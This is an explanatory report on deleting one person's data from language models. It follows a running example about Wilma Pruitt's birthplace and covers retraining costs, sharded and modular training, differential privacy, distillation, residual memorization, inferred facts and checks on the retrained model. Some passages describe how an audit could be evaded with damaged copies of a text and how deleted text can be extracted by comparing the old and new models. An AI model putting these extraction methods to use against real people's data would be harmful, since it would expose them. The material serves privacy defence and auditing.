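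The same objection applies to the method of Roland and colleagues. They add a small, separate module for each sensitive subject and direct most of what the model learns about that subject into it. Deleting the module leaves a model that performs much like one trained on filtered data. One training run can therefore replace several, for example if a company wants to offer virology knowledge only to trusted laboratories. But in the main experiment, half of the updates on sensitive text also changed the shared weights, which remain after the deletion. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that removed slightly less biology knowledge than data filtering did.

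### What AI companies report

AI companies filter their training data but publish little about how. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous text, especially about biosecurity. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using "advanced data filtering processes" to reduce personal information, and classifiers to prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence about filtering, which mentions only personal information. The separate public summary of the training data says that OpenAI may also use keywords, classifiers and matching against known files to keep out illegal content. Anthropic's system card lists deduplication (deleting repeated text) and classification.

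None of these statements gives the amount of text deleted or the effect on the model. O'Brien and colleagues criticized several companies for the same omissions in 2025. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies could easily afford such studies but were "incredibly secretive", partly for competitive reasons and partly out of concern about copyright.

Companies apply these filters before they train a model, so a request like Pruitt's can take effect only in the next model they train from scratch. If a company made only a general promise to reduce personal information, she also couldn't tell whether her father's obituary was still in the data. To find out, she or a regulator would have to see the company's records of the retraining.

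## What retraining costs, and ways to do less of it

How long Pruitt has to wait for the next full retraining depends largely on what it costs. The computing costs about as much as a new car for a small model and hundreds of millions of dollars for one of the largest.

### Counting the operations

The number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model is roughly

C = 6·P·D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. To predict a token, the model multiplies each weight by a value and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per weight. Working out the corrections takes about four more, two to trace the error back through the layers and two to find how much each weight contributed to it.

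The models in *Deep Ignorance*, which resisted fine-tuning on the removed subject for so long, had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens each. The rule gives

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

The actual number was higher. O'Brien and colleagues measured about 8.32·P·D, or 3.14 × 10²², mainly because their software saved memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. They used Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which performed 558 trillion operations per second on average, or 56% of the maximum that Nvidia states. One training run therefore took

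3.14 × 10²² / (558 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 15,600 chip-hours

With 128 chips, that is about five days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $31,000.

The contract for all the project's pretraining came to $476,000, about 15 times the cost of one run, because the researchers trained several models. A company that tries out different filters, or has to restart a failed run, will also pay for more than one. Filtering the data needed less than 1% as many operations as a training run, but it took 18% as many chip-hours (2,880, from 80 H100s running for about a day and a half), presumably because the chips were idle for much of the time.

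### The largest models

The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took 246 million H100-hours to train. This is about 16,000 times as much as the 6.9-billion-weight model. The run cost an estimated $490 million and used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. These figures are uncertain because they rely on vague public statements from xAI.

Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any that Epoch AI knows of, but companies keep many of their figures secret. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, so the best models of late 2026 may have needed several times as much as Grok 4.

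Repeating a training run is much cheaper than developing the model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024, only about 10% went to the runs that produced its released models. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A company that retrains a model to delete some documents already knows how to train it, so it can skip most of this other spending.

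A leading company could probably afford one extra run. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure for all purposes in the third quarter of 2026. But no company could afford to retrain for every request. If one request came in each day, retraining a model the size of Grok 4 each time would cost $179 billion a year.

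Retraining an old model gets easier as data centers grow. In December 2025, the largest could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month (Lee, 2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Lee expects a Microsoft site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Complying with an order to retrain a model from 2023 would therefore be a minor expense for the biggest companies, though few customers would now want such an old model.

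### Delay, repeated work and the next request

Retraining also takes months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Repeating that run on the same chips would take just as long, and OpenAI could not use them for a new model during that time.

After pretraining, the company has to repeat the later stages, in which the model learns to answer questions and follow instructions. Some of these stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and is rewarded for the good ones. Denain and Wu assume that chips run less efficiently during reinforcement learning than during pretraining, so each operation costs more. The company also has to repeat its safety tests, because the new model has different weights and may behave differently. Customers who fine-tuned the old model will need to fine-tune the new one.

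Someone else may ask the company to delete a document a week after the run begins. If the model has already trained on it, the company must go back to an earlier checkpoint or start again. With a new request every week, the company might never finish a run, so it needs a cutoff date after which new requests wait for the next one. Suppose the company starts a run every six months, and training and testing take four months. A request then takes between four and ten months to take effect, with an average of seven. The GDPR normally allows one month, so Pruitt will need the filter in the meantime.

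Handling requests together makes each one much cheaper. A $490 million run costs $490,000 per request if it covers 1,000 requests, and $4,900 per request if it covers 100,000. If the company already planned to train a new model from scratch, the only extra cost is finding and deleting the documents. But the company must then stop using the old model, which some customers may want to keep.

### Sharded training

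A company can also arrange the first training so that it never has to repeat all of it. In the method that Bourtoule and colleagues proposed, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), the developer takes these steps:

1. Divide the training documents at random into S parts, called shards, and divide each shard into R slices.
2. For each shard, train a separate model from random weights on the first slice and save a copy. Continue training on the first two slices, save another copy, and so on until the model has trained on the whole shard. The models never exchange updates.
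3. To answer a question, run all S models and combine their answers by a vote or by averaging their probabilities.
4. To delete a document, find its shard and slice, go back to the copy saved just before that slice, and repeat the training from there without the document.

Only one of the models ever trained on the document, so the others can stay as they are. If the developer handles K deletions together and they fall on shards at random, the expected share of the data to retrain on is about

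1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

With 20 shards, one deletion means retraining 5% of the system. Ten deletions affect about 8 shards (40%), and 100 affect nearly all of them (99.4%). The table compares the amount of retraining with and without shards, where 1 is one full retraining.

| Deletions | No shards, one at a time | No shards, together | 20 shards, one at a time | 20 shards, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
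| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.99 |

Sharding therefore helps most when a company gets few requests or has to act on each one quickly. If it can collect 100 requests first, splitting the data into 20 shards saves almost no retraining. Pruitt's request alone would affect three or four shards on average, because her four documents would probably be in different ones. Bourtoule and colleagues found that a developer can save time by using information about which data people are likely to want deleted. Here, the company could put obituaries and family-history pages in the same few shards.

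The slices save less. For a single deletion, dividing a shard into R slices reduces its retraining to 2/3 + 1/(3R) of what it would otherwise be. Ten slices bring it down to 70%, and adding more can't bring it below two thirds. With several deletions in a shard, the developer has to retrain from the earliest slice affected, so the saving soon disappears.

Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that sharding stops saving time at about three deletions per shard. They consider this acceptable because people ask for only about one in a million items to be deleted. But language models train on so much data that this rate still means many deletions. The main dataset in *Deep Ignorance* had 410 million documents, so one in a million would be 410 deletions, enough to affect all 20 shards. Staying below three per shard would take at least 137 shards.

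More shards make the system less accurate, because each model learns from less data. On simple tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits, accuracy fell by more than 5 percentage points with more than 20 shards. The loss was much larger on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories. The ordinary model had the right category among its top five predictions 92.9% of the time. Sharding lowered this by 16 points on average when the system combined the models' predictions by voting, and by 12 when it averaged their probabilities.

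With 10 shards, starting each shard's model from one already trained on other pictures reduced the loss to less than 1 point. But the guarantee then no longer covers the data used to train the starting model. With a language model, that could be the pretraining data, where the company's model learned Pruitt's birthplace.

The largest network in these tests, ResNet-50, has only about 25 million weights. In *DP2Unlearning*, Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025) consider SISA impractical for large language models because so many models would have to be stored and run. With 20 shards, every answer would require running 20 models. Such a system could probably also answer fewer questions about obscure facts. If Pruitt's four documents were in four different shards, each model would learn her birthplace from a single wording, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that models can rarely use facts learned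 that way.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that the exact guarantee holds only for requests that do not depend on the models the company has released. Pruitt's request does depend on them, because she complained about what the chatbot told people. Whether a chatbot reveals a birthplace may depend on how the documents were divided. If people mostly delete what the chatbot reveals, the remaining documents are no longer divided purely at random, as they would be in a fresh start. The effect of one request is probably tiny. The paper also gives guarantees for this kind of request, using a version that draws each shard independently, so that a document can be in several.

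### Modules that can be taken out

Running 20 complete models is wasteful, since most of what they learn is the same. A developer can instead train one shared model on data that nobody is likely to withdraw, and a small add-on for each of the other collections. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the add-on that learned from it.

Al Mahmud and colleagues describe one such method, Adapter Partition and Aggregation (APA), designed for language models that recommend products. APA trains a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each shard. It answers as fast as an ordinary model, but they say it needs a lot of memory, doesn't scale well to large datasets and generalizes poorly. It guarantees exact removal only for data used to train the adapters, not for data used to train the underlying model.

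FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI introduced in 2025, lets data owners train the modules themselves. Each owner starts from the same public model and trains a module on private data without sharing the data. The developer then combines the modules into one model, which sends each token to the modules that suit it. An owner can withdraw at any time, and the developer can remove that owner's module without further training. The largest version, with 37 billion weights, did better than a standard model of the same type trained on all the data with the same amount of computing, so the separation did not seem to reduce accuracy.

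If the newspaper that profiled Pruitt had trained a module on its archive, it could remove the profile's influence by withdrawing the whole archive or by retraining its module without the profile. With Roland and colleagues' modules, by contrast, training on sensitive text also changed the shared weights. But the obituary and the two web pages would probably be in the public model, and removing them would still require full retraining.

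### Limiting each document's influence in advance

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of a calculation. Let A be the training procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one record, and R any set of possible models. Training satisfies the limit if

P[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ R]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, which gives very little protection. With ε = 0, the record has no influence, but Bourtoule and colleagues point out that the model then couldn't learn anything from the data. If each document counts as one record, the factors for Pruitt's four documents multiply, so even ε = 1 allows a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

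DP2Unlearning uses this limit to avoid starting from random weights. The developer first trains a base model with differential privacy and keeps it permanently. The developer then trains a copy on the original data without differential privacy, to regain the accuracy lost in the first stage, and deploys that copy. When a deletion request arrives, the developer discards the deployed copy and repeats the second stage from the base model, leaving out the deleted documents. The new model still retains what the base model learned from those documents, but the limit applies to their influence.

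Al Mahmud and colleagues tried two ways of protecting the base model. One limits how much each text can change the model during training and adds random noise. The other replaces noun phrases in the text with randomly chosen alternatives, favoring those closer in meaning, so "Duluth" might become "Fargo".

Al Mahmud and colleagues tested the method on TOFU's invented authors, using one model with about 1.5 billion weights and one with 7 billion. Only the second kind of protection was practical for the larger model. Unlearning 10 of the 200 authors took 45 minutes, compared with 96 minutes for retraining on the remaining authors. Preparing the model had taken 63 minutes longer than ordinary training, so the method would save time overall by the second request. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unlearned model's general ability was 0.53, compared with 0.57 after retraining. Forget Quality was 0.87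 for 10 authors but only 0.18 for 20. The researchers think the score for 20 authors understates the forgetting, because the unlearned and retrained models had nearly identical results on other measures.

The savings may not carry over to pretraining, which was too expensive to test. The method was faster because the second stage went through the data three times instead of six. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on most of their data only about once, so there would be no repeated passes to skip. A second stage that used all the remaining data would take as much compute as full retraining.

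The guarantee may also be weaker than it looks. When the developer replaces several phrases in a document, the values of ε add up. If the obituary has 30 such phrases, each with ε = 1, the total is 30. Al Mahmud and colleagues note that the inventors of differential privacy consider anything above 10 too weak. They argue that a statistical guarantee is acceptable because the GDPR doesn't require complete removal if the data are no longer personal. That argument is plausible when the total is small, but hard to defend when it is 30.

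### Copying the behavior into a fresh model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Further training often keeps information out of a model's answers without removing it from the weights. If such a model is the teacher, a student that starts from random weights and learns only from the teacher's answers should pick up its useful abilities without the hidden information.

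*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a paper from 2025, tested this idea and found that the removed information was much harder to restore by fine-tuning in such students than in their teachers. It also proposed a version that needs less computing, in which the student starts as a copy of the unlearned teacher with random noise added to its weights. More noise makes the hidden information harder to restore, but the student then needs more training to recover its other abilities. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computing. The tests used small models, with at most about 2 billion weights.

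The saving is limited because the teacher has to run too. If the teacher and student are the same size, each token takes about 2·P operations for the teacher's prediction and 6·P for the student's training. That is a third more than ordinary training, so distillation from random weights saves computing only if the student needs less than 75% as many tokens. It might, because the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token contain more information than the one token that came next.

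The evidence for distillation is only empirical. If the teacher still slightly favors "Duluth" in some contexts, the student can learn that preference, and it can also learn to avoid the answer suspiciously often. The four documents also influenced the teacher, so they indirectly influence everything the student learns from it.

### What the company can still choose

| Route | Must be planned before the first training | Effect on accuracy | Largest model tested | Guarantee |
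|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharded training | Yes | Large loss on complex tasks | About 25 million weights | Exact |
| Data owners' modules | Yes | No loss found overall | 37 billion | Exact for the data in the module |
| DP2Unlearning | Yes | Small loss | 7 billion, in fine-tuning only | Statistical |
| Distillation | No | Depends on the teacher and the amount of training | About 2 billion | Empirical |

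Pruitt's company trained its model in the ordinary way, so only distillation is still possible for the current one. Distillation could make the suppression harder to undo, which would be useful if the company wanted to release the weights. But it would not fulfill the promise to remove the documents' influence, so the company still has to delete them before its next full training run. For that run, it could put obituaries, family-history pages and similar material in a separate module, then handle many later requests like Pruitt's by retraining only that module.

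## What a retrained model can still produce

Even if the company leaves Pruitt's four documents out of its next full training run, the new chatbot could still tell someone that she was born in Duluth. The search may have missed a copy, other documents may imply the answer, or someone may supply it after training. Anyone who kept the old model may also be able to recover the deleted text.

### Deleted passages that came back

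In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether retraining stops a model from reproducing deleted text. They trained four models, with about 350 million to 2.8 billion weights, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The smallest model did this for 76,648 passages and the largest for 175,813.

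The researchers deleted these passages from the data and retrained each model from random weights. In the mildest version, they deleted only exact copies of the full 50-token passages. In the stricter versions, they deleted every 50-token stretch of the data that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with any of the memorized passages. The table gives the share of the deleted passages that each retrained model still completed word for word.

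| What they deleted | 350 million weights | 774 million | 1.6 billion | 2.8 billion | Share of all data deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 47.9% | 40.1% | 40.1% | 40.7% | 0.05% |
| Text sharing 20 tokens in a row | 9.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 0.6% |
| Text sharing 10 tokens in a row | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| Text sharing 5 tokens in a row | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 31% |

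The 40% is a share of the passages that the original model could reproduce, not of all deleted text. Models mostly memorize text that appears many times, and such text is also likely to exist in slightly different versions.

The leftovers support this explanation. After the exact deletion, many came from websites that use the same template for thousands of pages, such as surname histories that differ in little but the name. After the strictest deletion, most were patterns that a model can continue without having memorized the passage, such as the alphabet, the ten times table and a list of US states. GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on different data, could also complete a larger share of the leftovers as the deletion got stricter.

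Liu and colleagues randomly chose a few of the deleted passages that a retrained model could still produce, and found near-duplicates of every one in the training data. One was the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which remained in versions with a comma missing or a few words cut. The search took too much computation to repeat for all the passages, so the evidence is thin. But the researchers found no passage that a model seemed to have composed without either a near-duplicate or an obvious pattern to follow. The experiment therefore mostly shows that the deletion was incomplete, and is only weak evidence against retraining itself.

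If the new model recites a sentence from the obituary, that is a good reason to search the remaining data again, but it doesn't prove that the company trained on the obituary it had promised to delete.

### How different a copy can be

*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how much altered copies of a passage add to memorization, on a scale where 0.5 means memorization is undetectable and 1 means it is always detectable. Ten exact copies scored 0.90, and ten copies with 4 tokens replaced in each scored 0.87. With 32 tokens replaced in each, about a third of the passage, ten copies still scored 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single exact copy.

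The company searched for copies of the obituary by comparing runs of five words, a method that can miss reworded copies. If every third word differs, two versions share no five-word run, and the search scores their similarity at 0%.

Liu and colleagues also built such copies on purpose. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters that their models were very unlikely to have trained on, and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one test, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, at different positions in each version. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with 500 million weights could complete the original word for word. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also generally worked, because it changes how the software divides the text into tokens. Larger models usually needed less of the text to be left intact.

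A dishonest developer could train a model on many damaged copies of a text to keep that text in the model while passing an audit that looks only for shared runs. Nobody is likely to have put 2,000 damaged copies of an obituary online, but ordinary copies can also differ a lot, for example if software misread a scanned newspaper page.

A better search counts the edits needed to turn one passage into another. Liu and colleagues found the altered copies of the Sixth Amendment by allowing up to 20 edits in 50 tokens. They say this search takes a lot of computation, but Pruitt's company can first pick out the pages that mention her, her father or the funeral home, and then compare only those pages with the four documents.

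### The cost of deleting too much

The company could instead delete everything that shares five tokens in a row with the obituary, but this can be wasteful. In the experiment, the strictest deletion removed about 10.4 billion tokens, over 1,000 times the combined length of the memorized passages. Most of that text presumably only shared a common phrase with one of more than 70,000 passages. Shortening the required match from ten tokens to five removed another 29% of the data but lowered the share of passages the model reproduced by only about 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points.

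A single obituary would cause less damage, but it probably contains phrases such as "he is survived by his", which appear in many others. The company should therefore review a page that shares only a short run of words, rather than delete it automatically.

Deleting too little is just as easy when the target is a character like Spiderman instead of a text. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives the real example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. Its training data still included people's own photographs that show him, and the model can draw him when prompted.

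### Facts that other documents imply

Even a perfect search for copies of a fact leaves documents that reveal it only in combination. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can work out a fact that no training document states. The researchers gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between these and other cities. All the other cities were at least 2,000 kilometers away, so that no single distance would give away the answer. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models gave the right one, such as Paris, 56% of the time on average, with no distances in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

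The task was easier than it would be with ordinary training data, because the models trained only on about 5,000 examples per city, all in a similar form. They were also unreliable on some of the study's other tasks, such as working out mathematical functions. Treutlein and colleagues doubted that models of that time could infer dangerous knowledge in this way, but today's models are far more capable, so that doubt may no longer hold. Removing a whole subject such as virology could also leave thousands of hints behind, compared with only a few for Pruitt's birthplace.

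A few remaining documents are enough to reveal a removed fact if it follows logically from them. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that should forget that Camila Flores is Wyatt Ross's mother. If its answers still identify Xavier Ross as Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, anyone can infer the fact from them, even if the model never does.

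In one study, researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. For more than half of the facts, they found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts whose removal would prevent the model from deducing the original fact. They then tested four methods of further training, including gradient ascent and NPO. None could block every deduction of a single fact without destroying more than 20% of the unrelated facts. Full retraining avoids this collateral damage because the company chooses exactly which documents to delete, but it still has to identify the right ones.

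Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, describe a way to make that choice. Their software questions the original model about everything related to the target fact, and also looks for related names in the model's internal values. It then checks which chains of facts really imply the target. Finally it calculates a minimum cut, which is the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain:

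C* = the set C with the smallest Σ c(t), such that C contains at least one fact from every chain

Here c(t) is the penalty for giving up fact t. Wang and colleagues set it to the model's confidence in the fact, so the method tends to give up facts with lower confidence. The search takes about 80 seconds per target. They designed the method for further training, but a company could use the resulting list of facts to decide which documents to delete. The company would have to run the search before discarding the old model, and the search can miss chains.

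### What else has to go for Pruitt

Suppose the company's data still contains these five facts after it has deleted the four documents:

- A: Wilma Pruitt has a twin brother, Owen (1 document).
- B: Owen was born in Duluth (3 documents).
- C: Wilma was born at Lakeside Hospital (1 document, a booklet for the hospital's anniversary).
- D: Lakeside Hospital is in Duluth (400 documents).
- E: Owen was born at Lakeside Hospital (1 document).

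Four chains lead to her birthplace: A and B; C and D; A, E and D; and B, E and C. In the last one, the model can infer from Owen's birth that the hospital is in Duluth. For retraining, the number of documents is a more practical measure than the model's confidence. The table compares three ways to break all the chains.

| Facts to delete | Documents | What the new model loses |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2 | That the Pruitts are twins, and the hospital's history if only the booklet tells it |
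| B, C and E | 5 | Owen's birthplace, which he never asked anyone to remove, and the booklet |
| B and D | 403 | Owen's birthplace and most of what the data contains about the hospital |

Deleting A and C is clearly best. The company could keep most of the booklet by cutting only the line about Wilma.

The company can still keep the school newsletter that shows Pruitt attended kindergarten in Duluth, since many children start school in a town where they weren't born. But it can now follow a clearer rule than the one in its specification, deleting only material that makes the birthplace practically certain and keeping material that just makes it more likely.

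The four original documents also contained other useful information. The newspaper profile described Pruitt's work, the conference page listed other people's talks, the family-history page covered her relatives, and the obituary described her father's life. If no other document contains this information, the new model won't have it. Since Pruitt objects to any use of her data, the company probably has to remove the whole profile. On the conference and family-history pages, it could remove her entry and leave the rest.

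### Putting the information back

A user can also give a retrained model the information it lacks. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that must not discuss tigers. Its developer deletes every mention of tigers from the training data and retrains. But the model still has the concepts of cats, stripes and large size, so a user can describe a big striped cat and then ask about it. To prevent this, the developer would also have to delete stripes, which would make the model worse at discussing zebras.

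Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even exact removal can't control what a model is used for, so developers also need to filter prompts and answers. Their paper reports no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues later provided evidence for the argument. Their models, trained on filtered data, could answer questions about the removed biology accurately when given a summary. Shumailov and colleagues warn that filtering prompts and answers also has limits, since a refusal can show a malicious user which recipes are worth pursuing.

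The paper's argument is about dangerous or forbidden content and explicitly excludes deletion for privacy. Someone who pastes the obituary into the chatbot already has Pruitt's birthplace, so the chatbot reveals nothing new by repeating it.

If a chatbot can search the web and the obituary is still online, the search tool can add the obituary to the prompt, and a user who knew only Pruitt's name will get the answer. Retraining can't prevent this, so the company would need to keep running its filter, which it had planned to use only until the retraining. The company could also stop the search tool from opening the four pages, but the tool could still open copies on other sites.

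### Comparing the old model with the new one

Retraining can create a new risk if people have access to both the original and the retrained model. The two respond differently to the deleted text, so comparing them can help someone work out what the company deleted.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, measured this on news articles, TOFU's invented authors and biology papers. They gave the models the first part of each deleted text, or the question in TOFU's case, and counted how often they could recover the rest exactly:

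| Models used | News, authors and biology | Simulated medical records |
|---|---|---|
| New model only | 0.4–1.3% | 0% |
| Old model only | 5–38% | 14% |
| Both models | 7.5–44% | 21% |

The retrained model alone revealed almost none of the removed information. Most of the danger came from the old model still being available, since it revealed a lot by itself. Access to both models revealed more than access to the old one alone.

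The researchers started both versions from the same pretrained model and repeated only the fine-tuning, so the versions differed in little except the deleted text. Full retraining usually also adds newer data and other changes, which might better hide the differences caused by the deletion. However, adding ten times as much unrelated text as they had deleted reduced the leakage only slightly. Adding random noise during training reduced it more but badly damaged the model.

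*TRACE* (2026) shows that an attacker may not need the beginning of a deleted text to recover it. With access to the weights of the models from before and after the deletion, its method recovered 51% of the deleted news sentences word for word when the developer had used NPO, but only 5% after retraining. This is a strong argument for retraining, although the results come from a single model with 1.1 billion weights. The paper doesn't report how many sentences could be recovered from the old model alone in that test, so comparing the two models may have added little to the 5%.

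Companies often keep old versions to audit or undo a change. *TRACE* recommends making as few of these copies accessible as possible and strictly controlling who can use them. Pruitt's company never released its weights, but some customers could see the model's probabilities and may have saved them. Others have their own fine-tuned copies of the old model, which the company also has to withdraw. If the company had released the weights, anyone who had downloaded them could make the comparison.

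### Checks before calling the model clean

The first two checks belong before the training run, while the company can still correct the data cheaply.

1. Test the search with altered copies. The documents that the company hides in the data to test its search should include versions of the obituary with misspellings, missing punctuation, cut sentences or a different language. It removes these test copies before training.
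2. Look for chains of facts. Someone questions the old model about Pruitt's relatives, schools and hospital, and checks whether the remaining documents together make her birthplace practically certain.
3. Ask the new model to continue the deleted texts. The company gives it the first half of each sentence from the four documents. It does the same with invented obituaries, to see which endings are just stock phrases. If the model completes a sentence that contains specific details, the company searches for a near-duplicate.
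4. Ask for the birthplace directly and in parts. The company repeats the 600 questions from its specification and the comparison with invented Minnesotans. It then asks whether Pruitt has a twin and where he was born. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that tests which ignore such related facts often make unlearning look much more successful than it is.
5. Test the whole product as well as the model. The company repeats the questions with web search turned on, first with the filter and then without it. If "Duluth" appears only without the filter, the filter has to stay.
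6. Check what the deletions cost. The company tests the facts that its specification promised to keep, and adds questions about Lakeside Hospital.
7. Account for every old copy. The company lists the old model's checkpoints, backups and customer versions, and deletes them or locks them away. If it keeps one for an audit, it records who can use it and when it will be deleted.

A company that has to delete many texts, such as song lyrics, can also test its deletions by training a small model first. Liu and colleagues trained their model with 1.6 billion weights in about eight days on one H100 chip, which would cost less than $400 at $2 an hour. A small model can reveal missed copies of texts that are repeated often, but it may never learn a fact as rare as Pruitt's birthplace, and it may not make inferences that a larger model can.

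If the finished model fails the third or fourth check, the company has to keep the filter running, tell Pruitt what it found, and exclude the documents responsible from the next full training run.
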